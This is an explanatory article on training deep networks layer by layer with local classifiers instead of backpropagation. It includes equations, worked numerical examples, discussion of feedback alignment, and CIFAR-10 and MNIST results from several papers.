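# Training deep networks layer by layer with local classifiers instead of backpropagation

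## What backpropagation requires of a network

A deep neural network is a chain of layers, each a simple computation that turns one list of numbers into another and passes it on. Nearly all such networks learn by backpropagation, which measures a single error at the end of the chain and uses it to work out how every layer should change. Local training instead gives each layer, or each short run of layers, its own error, usually from a small attached classifier, and no correction travels back from the layers above.

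Engineers have pursued layer-by-layer training because they want to train large networks with less memory and less waiting. Neuroscientists are interested in it because they want to know how a brain trains many stages of neurons at once, since it seems unable to run backpropagation in its textbook form. Both groups' objections to backpropagation start from the same few equations.

### Backpropagation in three layers

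Take a network that looks at a small image and names the digit in it. The input $x$ is a list of pixel brightnesses. The first layer multiplies $x$ by a table of numbers, its weights $W_1$, adds a list of offsets $b_1$, and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that come out are the layer's activities, $h_1$, loosely comparable to the firing rates of neurons. Two more layers follow:

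$$z_1 = W_1 x + b_1, \qquad h_1 = \sigma(z_1)$$
$$z_2 = W_2 h_1 + b_2, \qquad h_2 = \sigma(z_2)$$
$$\hat{y} = W_3 h_2 + b_3$$

This is the forward pass. The last layer skips $\sigma$, and $\hat{y}$ holds the network's answer, say one score per digit.

A loss $L$ compares the network's answer $\hat{y}$ with the correct answer $y$ and gives a single number that grows as the answer gets worse. Here, $L$ can be half the squared distance between the two answers. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which $L$ changes as that weight increases. For each example, training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers $L$. The gradient is easy to find for $W_3$ but harder for $W_1$, because $W_1$ affects the loss only through everything after it.

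Backpropagation solves this by starting at the end. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, writes the method as a recursion, which for three layers comes to

$$\delta_3 = \hat{y} - y$$
$$\delta_2 = W_3^{\top} \delta_3 \odot \sigma'(z_2)$$
$$\delta_1 = W_2^{\top} \delta_2 \odot \sigma'(z_1)$$

Each $\delta_\ell$ is the error of layer $\ell$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_\ell$ (for the last layer, with respect to $\hat{y}$). The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$, and $W_3^{\top}$, the transpose of $W_3$, is the same table of weights read in the reverse direction, from layer 3 to layer 2. With the errors in hand, the gradient for any layer's weights is

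$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_\ell} = \delta_\ell \, h_{\ell-1}^{\top}, \qquad h_0 = x.$$

So each weight changes in proportion to the activity of the neuron it comes from times the error of the neuron it goes to.

A network with one neuron per layer and no $\sigma$ or offsets shows this dependence. If the input is 2 and the weights are 0.5, 3 and −1, the activities are 1 and 3, and the output is −3. If the correct answer is −1, the output error is −2. Backpropagation then gives the second layer an error of −1 × −2 = 2 and the first layer an error of 3 × 2 = 6, so the gradient for the first weight is 6 × 2 = 12. Both later weights are factors in this gradient, so changing either one also changes the right correction to the first weight.

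### Memory and waiting

The weight gradients contain $h_{\ell-1}$ and the recursion contains $\sigma'(z_\ell)$. Both come from the forward pass, so the machine has to store every layer's activities until the backward recursion reaches that layer. In a large network, these activities can take far more memory than the weights. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, measured memory use while training a language model of about 400 million weights on one graphics processor. Activities accounted for 27.7 GiB of the 29.2 GiB in use at the peak.

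The stored activities of a large network don't fit on the processor chip, so they also have to move to external memory during the forward pass and back during the backward pass. In *Deep supervised learning using local errors*, Mostafa, Ramesh and Cauwenberghs (2017) pointed out that processors of the time held a few tens of megabytes on the chip, while the weights and activities of a large image network took up several hundred megabytes to several gigabytes. These transfers use energy, and memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed.

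Layers have to wait because the recursion runs backward from the output. Computing $\delta_1$ requires $\delta_2$, which requires $\delta_3$, which requires $\hat{y}$, so layer 1 is the first to finish its forward pass but the last to receive its error signal. *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2016) named three forms of this dependence. Under forward locking, a layer cannot compute until the layers before it have computed. Under update locking, it cannot change its weights until the layers after it have run forward. Under backwards locking, it cannot change them until those later layers have also run backward. Work on local training commonly uses "update locking" more broadly to cover both of the last two, meaning that a layer can neither change its weights nor release its stored activities until the error has come back from all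 later layers.

Jaderberg and colleagues concede that this does little harm in a plain network on a single machine, but it causes problems when the network is distributed. In their example, many clients share one part of a model, and that part can update only as fast as the slowest client returns its gradient. Splitting a language model across several machines has a similar effect, since activations must cross each boundary in one direction and gradients in the other. Moon and colleagues note that the backward pass makes the machines' schedules depend on one another.

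### What a neuron would have to be told

The transposes $W_3^{\top}$ and $W_2^{\top}$ pose little difficulty for a computer, which can read the same stored matrix with its rows and columns swapped. In a brain, the entries of $W_3$ are the strengths of synapses, which pass signals in only one direction, and a neuron in layer 2 has no evident way to access the strengths of its connections to layer 3. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) trace the name for this difficulty, the weight transport problem, to Stephen Grossberg.

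Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was the best-known early critic. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he called most neural networks of the day unrealistic in important respects. Crick wrote that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*, 2021). According to Lillicrap and colleagues, one of his reasons was that backpropagation, taken literally, needs information to travel rapidly back along the axon from each synapse. Neurons do move material backward along their axons, but later experiments found that this movement is orders of magnitude slower than forward signals.

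The errors could instead return through a second set of connections. According to *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry*, every forward connection from neuron a to neuron b would then need a partner of equal strength from b to a. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reports that connections in both directions are more common in the cortex than expected by chance, but they are not always present. Where they are, some mechanism would still have to make their strengths equal.

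The correct answer $y$ appears only in the equation for $\delta_3$, so every other layer learns from an error that began at the output layer. The synapses that physiologists have studied, however, appear to change according to what is present at the synapse, chiefly the activity of the two neurons it joins. Whittington and Bogacz call this lack of a local error historically a major criticism of backpropagation, and their review concentrates on it.

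The last requirement is two separate phases. The $\delta$s pass through the network after the $h$s and must not disturb them, so something has to switch the whole network back and forth between the two phases. Mostafa and colleagues add that in a circuit of neurons, cells would have to store their past activity and replay it just as the matching error arrived. A computer running backpropagation has to store past activities in memory too.

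*Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* (Bengio, Lee and colleagues, 2015) lists six biological objections to backpropagation: it needs symmetric weights, it needs precisely clocked phases, its backward computation is purely linear, it requires the exact slope $\sigma'$ at each neuron's current state, real neurons send spikes rather than smooth values, and nobody knows where the target $y$ would come from. Whittington and Bogacz shortened the list to three: the lack of a local error, symmetric weights and unrealistic neurons. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) keeps those three and adds update locking, stored activities and the need to unroll networks with feedback loops through time. The three additions are also practical problems when training on graphics processors with limited memory.

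All this is weaker evidence against the brain doing something that amounts to backpropagation than against it running the literal algorithm. Whittington and Bogacz argue that models with simple synaptic rules have overturned the dogma that backpropagation is too complicated for a brain. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* adds physiological support. Researchers have recorded responses to mismatches between expectation and input in humans, monkeys, mice and birds, and certain cells in the upper layers of the cortex look like neurons that encode errors. This evidence is ambiguous, because error neurons would also be expected if each area computed its own error. As of November 2026, *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) still described the plausibility of backpropagation as disputed.

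A network can also learn when only some of these requirements are met. Lillicrap and colleagues replaced $W_3^{\top}$ with a fixed table of random numbers, a method they named feedback alignment. It works as long as the resulting signal points, on average, within 90 degrees of the true one, and during training the forward weights come to roughly agree with the random ones. The network misclassified 2.1% of handwritten digits, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) found that the method did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Al Mubasher and Awad put its accuracy there at roughly a quarter of backpropagation's.

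A variant, direct feedback alignment, sends the output error straight to every layer without weight transport. It relaxes update locking, as Al Mubasher and Awad say, but only partly. Layers no longer wait for one another during the backward pass, but *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification* (2026) notes that they still wait for the forward pass to reach the output, since they need the error from there.

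### Cutting the network into blocks

Local training gets rid of the distant error itself. It divides the network into $K$ blocks, each a single layer or several consecutive ones, and connects them like this:

$$h_k = f_k(\mathrm{sg}[h_{k-1}])$$

Here $f_k$ is the function that block $k$ computes, and $h_k$ is the block's output. The stop-gradient operation, sg, returns its input unchanged in the forward pass, but its derivative is treated as zero in the backward pass. It therefore leaves the network's forward computation unchanged and stops any error that reaches the start of a block from passing into the block before it.

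Each block has a local head $g_k$, usually a small classifier, that predicts the label $y$ from the block's output $h_k$. A local loss $L_k = \ell(g_k(h_k), y)$ measures the error. Training reduces the sum of all the local losses, but because of the stop-gradients, $L_k$ can change only the weights of block $k$ and its head. The last block's head is the network's real output layer, and the other heads are normally discarded after training. With a single block ($K = 1$) there are no stop-gradients, and the scheme is ordinary end-to-end training, in which one loss at the output trains every layer together.

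Backpropagation still runs inside each block, but its requirements shrink to the size of the block. A machine has to store the activities of only one block and its head, and the block can update as soon as that head has produced an error. Some weight transport remains, because the error must pass from the head back into the block. Mostafa and colleagues use heads with fixed random weights, but they still need weight transport for that single step. Forward locking also remains, because block 3 cannot start processing an image until block 2 has finished with it.

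Local classifiers also require the label $y$ at every block, whereas backpropagation needs it only at the output. A computer can copy the label to each block, but a brain would have to deliver some kind of teaching signal to every area that learns, which is a much larger assumption.

Local training also reduces coordination between layers. Under backpropagation, $\delta_1$ carries information to layer 1 about which features would have helped layers 2 and 3. A block that trains only on its own local loss is greedy, meaning that it learns features that help its own head, whether or not they help later blocks. Mostafa and colleagues acknowledge that this compromises a core tenet of backpropagation, that all weights are adjusted together towards one objective. They argue for local training anyway because later layers still build on the features of earlier ones, and in their experiments the local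 classifiers became more accurate with depth.

### From preparation to replacement

The idea of training a network one layer at a time is older than backpropagation's rise. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, trace it to work by Ivakhnenko and Lapa in 1965 and also find it in work by Fahlman and Lebiere in 1990. These early systems handled very simple problems, and their main purpose was to let a network grow until its structure suited the data. They can therefore fit the usual account, which Quanta Magazine follows, that no one knew how to train hidden layers (those between input and output) effectively until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation in 1986.

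Layer-by-layer training returned in 2006 and 2007, but only as a way to set a network's starting weights. Hinton and colleagues, and then Bengio and colleagues, trained deep networks greedily and without labels. Each layer learned to model or reconstruct its own input before they added the next. Then they attached a classifier and trained the whole network with backpropagation. Bengio's group also tried a version with labels, much closer to today's local heads, but it did not produce effective starting weights with the techniques of the time. By 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues were training a large image network from scratch, and layer-by-layer pretraining had become unnecessary.

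In 2017, Mostafa and colleagues left out the final round of backpropagation and trained networks on small images using only local errors. Two years later, Belilovsky and colleagues did the same on ImageNet, without fine-tuning the whole network, and presented the result as the first competitive alternative to end-to-end training of image networks at that scale. In 2026, Moon and colleagues used the approach to train language models with up to 400 million weights from scratch.

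## Training one layer from its own classifier, step by step

In 2017, Mostafa and colleagues proposed one of the simplest forms of local training. Every block is a single layer, and every local head is a table of random numbers that never changes. One update takes a few lines of arithmetic and can be done by hand. The 2018 journal version keeps the method and repeats most of the experiments, with somewhat different results.

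### From activity to update

The paper writes $y$ for the activity of a layer (called $h$ in the equations above) and $t$ for the correct class. A layer with input $x$, weights $W$ and offsets $b$ learns as follows:

$$y = f(Wx + b)$$
$$s = My$$
$$e_s = \frac{\partial E}{\partial s}$$
$$e_y = (K e_s) \odot f'(Wx + b)$$
$$\Delta W = -\eta \, e_y x^{\top}, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta \, e_y$$

The first line is the ordinary forward pass, and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero.

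The second line is the local head. The matrix $M$ has one row per class and one column per neuron, so with ten classes and 1,000 neurons it holds 10,000 numbers, all drawn at random before training starts. Multiplying $M$ by the activity gives $s$, one score per class.

The local loss $E$ then compares the scores with the correct class. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which first turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

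$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad E = -\ln p_t.$$

The loss is near zero when the correct class has a probability near one. Its gradient $e_s$ is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct class, so it is positive for every wrong class and negative for the correct one.

The matrix $K$ carries this error from the classes back to the neurons. The slope $f'$ is one for an active neuron and zero for an inactive one, so inactive neurons receive no error. The weights then change as in backpropagation, by the error times the input times a learning rate $\eta$. If $K$ is the transpose of $M$, this update is exact gradient descent on $E$, and the layer and its head are then equivalent to a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights.

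Mostafa and colleagues warned in 2018 that the term "random classifier" can mislead, because the weights are random but the labels are the real ones. At the start, $M$ is useless because the layer's activities are unrelated to it. Ordinary training would improve $M$, but here $M$ stays fixed and the layer adapts to it. Each column of $M$ sets how much one neuron counts for or against each class, so a neuron whose column favours "cat" over "ship" reduces the loss by becoming more active for cats. When a layer has far more neurons than there are classes, many different patterns of activity produce the right scores, so almost any $M$ works.

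*Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) uses an extreme version of this idea. Each neuron in every learned layer is assigned to a single class before training, which changes the connection weights but not the assignments. This resembles an $M$ with only one non-zero entry in each column.

### One update by hand

Take a layer with two inputs, two neurons and two classes, and leave out the offsets:

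$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad K = M^{\top}.$$

The correct class is class 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. Under this $M$, activity in neuron 1 counts for class 1 and against class 2, and activity in neuron 2 does the reverse.

The forward pass gives $Wx = (1, 0.5)$. Both numbers are positive, so $f$ leaves them alone, the activity is $y = (1, 0.5)$, and both slopes are 1. The scores are

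$$s = My = (1 - 0.5,\; -1 + 0.5) = (0.5,\; -0.5),$$

which correspond to probabilities of 0.731 for class 1 and 0.269 for class 2. The head favours the wrong class, and the loss is $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$.

Subtracting 1 at the correct class gives the error in the scores, and $K$ returns it to the neurons:

$$e_s = (0.731,\; -0.731), \qquad e_y = K e_s = (1.462,\; -1.462).$$

Neuron 1 was too active and neuron 2 not active enough. The weight change is

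$$\Delta W = -0.1 \begin{pmatrix} 1.462 \\ -1.462 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.146 & -0.292 \\ 0.146 & 0.292 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second input was twice as large as the first, so its weights change twice as much. Running the same input through the new weights gives an activity of $(0.269, 1.231)$ and scores of $(-0.962, 0.962)$. The probability of class 2 is now 0.873, up from 0.269, and the loss has fallen to 0.136. In a deeper network, the next layer would take this layer's activity as its $x$ and be trained in the same way with its own $M$.

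### When the error returns through other weights

Setting $K$ equal to the transpose of $M$ is weight transport again, on a small scale. So Mostafa and colleagues also tried return weights that differ from $M^{\top}$. The example above shows what can happen. Consider two alternatives:

$$K_a = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.2 \\ -0.4 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.9 \\ -0.4 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

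The sizes of the numbers in $K_a$ are arbitrary, but each has the same sign as the matching entry of $M^{\top}$. The error that reaches the neurons is $(0.512, -0.950)$, which still pushes neuron 1 down and neuron 2 up, though by unequal amounts. After the update, the probability of class 2 rises to 0.614, a smaller increase than before.

In $K_b$, only two of the four signs match, about what chance would give. The neurons now receive $(-0.512, 0.146)$. The update makes neuron 1 more active and neuron 2 less active, and the probability of the correct class drops from 0.269 to 0.160. Training longer on this example only lowers that probability further, because $M$ and $K_b$ are both fixed and the update always pushes the neurons in the same direction.

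Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, give a condition that separates the two cases. In the notation used here, and leaving the slopes aside, it is

$$e_s^{\top} M K e_s > 0.$$

This is the 90-degree requirement of feedback alignment written as a formula. When it holds, a small enough step reduces the loss. The left-hand side is 4.28 for $K = M^{\top}$, 2.14 for $K_a$ and −0.96 for $K_b$.

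In a large layer, the condition holds for nearly any error if each number in $K$ has the same sign as the corresponding number in $M$. Each diagonal entry of the product $MK$ is a sum over all the neurons of one number from $M$ times the corresponding number from $K$. If the signs agree, every term is positive and the total grows with the number of neurons. The off-diagonal entries mix positive and negative terms, which largely cancel, so the product is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. If $K$ is independent of $M$, the terms in the diagonal entries largely cancel too, and the returned error is nearly at right angles to the useful one.

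The experiments support this. The network lost little accuracy when $K$ and $M$ had matching signs but independent magnitudes. When $K$ was entirely independent of $M$, the network failed to learn, and its error rate on handwritten digits stayed near chance.

### What the scheme removes and what it keeps

When each block is a single layer, training doesn't require a long backward pass, storing activities across layers, or transporting the main weights. Mostafa and colleagues calculate that this greatly reduces memory traffic.

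One backward step remains, from the class scores through $K$ to the neurons, and it still uses the slope $f'$. With a fixed head, weight transport in this step is much less demanding than in backpropagation, because $K$ has to match $M$ only once, before training begins, while backpropagation's return weights have to follow the forward weights through every update. A head that learns would lose this advantage. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) argues, for a related method, that a fixed readout needs no weight transport at all.

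Every layer still needs a label. Mostafa and colleagues present the short error loop as a possible biological mechanism, but they assume in their equations that the label is available.

The heads are also useful after training because each one produces a classification. When time or energy is short, the network can stop at an early layer and use that layer's classification, with some loss of accuracy.

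### One layer at a time, or all at once

Since no layer depends on the layers above it, the layers can train sequentially or simultaneously. In sequential training, the first layer trains on the whole dataset until it stops improving. Its weights are then frozen, and the second layer trains on the first layer's output, and so on up the network. In simultaneous training, each batch of images passes through the network once, and each layer updates its weights when the batch reaches it.

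Sequential and simultaneous training use the same local losses and differ only in the input to each layer. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019), in *Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs*, describe them as different ways of solving one greedy problem. In sequential training a layer receives a fixed set of features, whereas in simultaneous training those features keep changing because the layers below are still learning.

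Belilovsky and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the upper layers can converge despite the potentially serious handicap of inputs that change during training. Let $c^t$ be the distance between the distribution of a layer's inputs at step $t$ and its final distribution. If these distances have a finite sum over training, and the usual assumptions about step sizes and smooth losses hold, the layer converges with a delay that depends on $c^t$. The theorem assumes that the layer below converges, so it has to be applied from the bottom of the network upwards.

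They also compared sequential and simultaneous training on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had six layers, and each layer trained for 50 passes over the data under both methods. At the fourth layer, simultaneous training soon caught up with sequential training and sometimes generalized better.

Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, found a clearer difference with ResNet-18, a standard image network, split into ten blocks. With linear heads, simultaneous training reached 89.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and sequential training reached 86.6%. With larger heads, the figures were 89.9% and 86.2%. Some of this gap may come from the schedule, since each block trained for 100 passes over the data in the sequential runs and 400 in the simultaneous ones.

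Whether layers are trained sequentially or simultaneously doesn't always matter. *Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2024), which uses a different kind of local loss, reports 80.75% on CIFAR-10 for sequential training and 80.60% for simultaneous training. Sequential training can also work well. In their work on ImageNet, Belilovsky and colleagues trained a five-layer network sequentially and got 88.3% on CIFAR-10, close to the 89.0% of AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network trained end to end.

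Sequential training is easier to analyse and trains only one layer at a time, but the total time grows with the number of layers. Simultaneous training can train all the layers in parallel and is the version that could be faster in practice.

### The rival: feedback alignment

Mostafa and colleagues measured their method against feedback alignment. In the three-layer network described earlier, it gives the hidden layers these errors:

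$$\delta_2 = (B_3 \delta_3) \odot \sigma'(z_2), \qquad \delta_1 = (B_2 \delta_2) \odot \sigma'(z_1),$$

where the fixed random matrices $B_3$ and $B_2$ replace $W_3^{\top}$ and $W_2^{\top}$.

At first sight this should fail for the same reason as an independent $K$. It works because the forward weights are free to move. Lillicrap and colleagues show this with a network small enough to solve exactly: one input $x$, one hidden neuron with weight $W_0$, one output neuron with weight $W$, and no nonlinearity. The task is to reproduce the input, so the product $W_0 W$ should be 1. With an output error $e$ (here the target minus the output), the updates are

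$$\Delta W_0 \propto B e x, \qquad \Delta W \propto e W_0 x.$$

If both weights start at zero and $B = 1$, only $W_0$ can change at first, and it grows because $B$ is positive. A positive $W_0$ then makes $W$ grow too. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating gives $W = W_0^2/2$. Learning stops when $W_0 W = 1$, at about $W_0 = 1.26$ and $W = 0.79$. If $B$ were −1, both weights would become negative, and their product would still reach 1. In both cases $W$ ends up with the same sign as $B$, so the error sent back through $B$ is useful. The random return weights shape the hidden layer, and the output weights then learn from it.

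The alignment is also robust. When Lillicrap and colleagues randomly removed half of the forward and half of the return connections, the network still misclassified only 2.4% of handwritten digits, the same percentage as a network trained by backpropagation with all its connections.

Mostafa and colleagues explain that an independent $K$ fails because a fixed $M$ rules out this kind of adaptation. Nøkland (2016) states more generally, in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, that random feedback to a hidden layer will not reduce the loss if the layers above it do not adapt. Backpropagation does not have this problem because it computes the error using the actual weights above, whether or not they are learning.

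In Nøkland's own method, direct feedback alignment, each hidden layer has its own random matrix. The first layer's error is

$$\delta_1 = (D_1 \delta_3) \odot \sigma'(z_1).$$

The error skips the layers in between, so it doesn't shrink or grow on its way down. With very simple starting weights, direct feedback alignment was the only one of the three methods that could train a network with 100 hidden layers on handwritten digits, reaching about 96% accuracy. Nøkland notes that backpropagation can also train such networks, given better starting weights. Random feedback had more trouble training a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. On CIFAR-10, this network reached 77.5% accuracy with backpropagation, 73.1% with direct feedback alignment and 72.9% with the original feedback alignment.

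### Results on three small image sets

The experiments used three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (digits from photos of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals). For MNIST, the network had three fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each. For the other two, it had three convolutional layers with 96, 128 and 256 filters, followed by two fully connected layers of 2,048 neurons. A convolutional layer's output is a stack of two-dimensional maps, which the method flattens into one long list before multiplying by $M$.

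In 2018, Mostafa and colleagues repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments with different software and a different optimizer, dropped SVHN, and added a network of ten convolutional layers. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network's last layer classified correctly. All the networks trained for 100 passes over the data. Only the runs in the first four columns used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to limit overfitting.

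| Method | MNIST, 2017 | MNIST, 2018 | SVHN, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 10 layers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| Local heads, trained | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| Local heads, fixed, $K = M^{\top}$ | 98.7 | 98.6 | 96.5 | 81.9 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| Local heads, fixed, $K$ matching in sign only | 98.6 | 98.5 | 96.3 | 81.2 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
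| Feedback alignment | 98.3 | 98.5 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 62.0 | 51.3 |

All the methods score within about half a percentage point of one another on MNIST, which is too easy to tell them apart. CIFAR-10 separates them more clearly, and in all three columns backpropagation does best, followed by trainable local heads, fixed heads, and feedback alignment.

The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the gaps between them. On the five-layer network, fixed heads beat feedback alignment by less than three points in 2017 and by 17 points in 2018. The architecture was the same, but the optimizer, the image preprocessing and the use of dropout had changed. Backpropagation did three points worse in the 2018 version, and feedback alignment did 17 points worse. The 2017 version attributed its unusually good result for feedback alignment to a large, well-regularized network, and the later figures fit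 that explanation. The 2017 abstract claims a win over feedback alignment on all three datasets, while the 2018 abstract claims one only on CIFAR-10.

Training the heads helped in every CIFAR-10 comparison, by 3.8 points in 2017 and by 7.2 on the ten-layer network. On the five-layer network in 2018, the gain was only 1.6 points, and the results with trained heads varied by about two points from run to run. The survey *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation* (2021) also cites this work as evidence that fixed heads produce weaker networks. Fixed heads keep $K$ constant, though, and they need almost no storage because a computer can regenerate the random numbers from a short seed.

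The individual heads show how much each layer adds. In the ten-layer network with fixed heads, the first head classified 36.5% of the test images correctly, the second 52.5% and the third 63.6%. Accuracy rose until the sixth layer, where it reached 75.9%, and the last four layers added nothing. With fixed heads, the ten-layer network did worse than the five-layer one (75.7% against 78.9%), whereas with backpropagation it did more than two points better.

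Mostafa and colleagues froze the early layers at their random starting weights to test whether the rise over the first layers could come from training the upper layers alone. In the five-layer network, freezing the first layer lowered the final accuracy from 78.9% to 75.4%, and freezing the first two lowered it to 68.3%. So the early layers do learn something that later layers can use. In the ten-layer network, however, freezing the first layer lowered accuracy by less than one point, so that layer's local training had contributed very little.

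Nearly all these networks, including the locally trained ones, classified their CIFAR-10 training images perfectly when trained without dropout. The exception was the ten-layer network trained with feedback alignment, which reached 77%. The locally trained networks therefore fall short of backpropagation in how well they generalize to new images.

### What became of these results

Even in 2017, MNIST could no longer distinguish between the methods, and later networks are much more accurate on CIFAR-10 than these. The ResNet-18 that Sakamoto and Sato trained end to end in 2024 scored 93.9%. The same network reached 89.3% when they trained it locally, with a trained linear head on every block. The gap of 4.6 points is about as large as the one that Mostafa and colleagues measured in 2018 with much weaker networks.

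Feedback alignment has had more trouble with larger networks. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, used it to train AlexNet on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and got 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing. They trace the problem to updates that point in too few independent directions. In a small convolutional network, 100 successive backpropagation updates to one layer covered almost 100 effectively independent directions, while those of feedback alignment covered about 12 by the end of training. Normalizing each layer's activity and using the Muon optimizer, which both spread the updates over more directions, raised ImageNet accuracy to 20.2%.

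Direct feedback alignment does better if backpropagation still runs inside large blocks. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) cut a 32-layer residual network into three blocks and reached 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.2% for backpropagation. The method failed on a small vision transformer, an image network built like a language model, where it reached 0.7% compared with 73.6% for backpropagation.

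Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed matrix approximates the layers above too crudely, because the right return weights depend on the current activity. They replace it with a small two-layer network on each block, which learns to predict the label from the block's activity. A stop-gradient keeps this network's own training from changing the block. The error from the real output then passes back through the small network into the block. Accuracy rose to 61.3% for the residual network and 66.3% for the transformer. The small network is built and trained just like a trainable local head, but the error it passes to the block comes from the full network's final output, so it is available only after that output has been computed.

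## How the choice of classifier and loss changes the result

The local heads described so far are linear classifiers. Changing a head's loss or making the head larger can shift accuracy by several points. With large enough heads, local training has matched end-to-end training even on ImageNet.

### A loss that compares images with one another

Nøkland and Eidnes (2019), in *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*, gave every hidden layer two heads. One is the familiar linear classifier. For a batch of images, let $H$ be the matrix whose columns are the layer's activities, one column per image. Let $Y$ hold the labels in the same order, each column a list of zeros with a single one at the correct class. The prediction loss is the usual cross-entropy,

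$$L_{\text{pred}} = \text{CrossEntropy}(Y,\; W^{\top} H),$$

where $W$ contains the classifier's trainable weights.

The other head computes a similarity-matching loss:

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \lVert S(g(H)) - S(Y) \rVert_F^2, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i^{\top} \tilde{x}_j}{\lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert \, \lVert \tilde{x}_j \rVert}.$$

Here $g$ is one small trainable layer. The function $S$ turns a batch into a square table with one entry $s_{ij}$ for every pair of images. The list $\tilde{x}_i$ holds the numbers for image $i$ minus their average, so $s_{ij}$ is the correlation between the activity patterns of images $i$ and $j$. It is 1 when the patterns are the same up to scale and near zero when they are unrelated. The outer bars denote the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two tables.

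The second table, $S(Y)$, depends only on the labels. With ten classes, its entry is 1 for two images of the same class and −1/9 for two of different classes. Suppose a batch contains two cats and a ship, and the layer gives the two cats a correlation of 0.2 and one of the cats a correlation of 0.5 with the ship. The squared errors are $(0.2 - 1)^2 = 0.64$ and $(0.5 + 0.11)^2 = 0.37$. Gradient descent raises the first correlation and lowers the second, so the patterns for cats move towards each other and away from the pattern for the ship.

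Over many batches, this groups the images by class. Any pattern can represent cats, as long as cats share it and other classes don't, so Nøkland and Eidnes describe the method as a kind of supervised clustering. The prediction loss allows more variety within a class, because a linear classifier can label two cat images correctly even when their activities are quite different, as long as both fall on the right side of its boundaries.

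The combined loss is a weighted sum,

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{pred}} + \beta\,L_{\text{sim}},$$

with $\beta$ set by hand to 0.99. The two losses have different scales, so this number doesn't mean that similarity matching provides 99% of the training signal.

### The CIFAR-10 results and a later rerun

The networks in these experiments resemble VGG, a 2014 family of plain convolutional networks. VGG8B has six convolutional and two fully connected layers, and VGG11B has eleven layers in all. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network misclassified.

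| Network | End-to-end | Prediction loss | Similarity loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8B | 5.99 | 8.40 | 7.16 | 5.58 |
| VGG11B | 5.56 | 8.39 | 6.70 | 5.30 |
| VGG11B, twice as wide | 4.91 | 7.30 | 6.66 | 4.42 |
| VGG11B, three times as wide | 5.02 | 7.37 | 9.34 | 3.97 |

Neither local loss alone matches end-to-end training, but the two combined beat it in every row of the table. Extra width also helps the combined loss more than it helps end-to-end training.

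The combined loss's advantage over end-to-end training comes from better generalization. End-to-end training reduced the error on the training images faster, and its final training error was generally as low or lower. The most extreme case was STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. Every method fitted those images almost perfectly, but the combined loss misclassified 20.5% of the test images, while end-to-end training misclassified 33.1%. Nøkland and Eidnes acknowledge that this advantage might disappear on a dataset as large as ImageNet, where overfitting matters less, but they lacked the computing time to test this.

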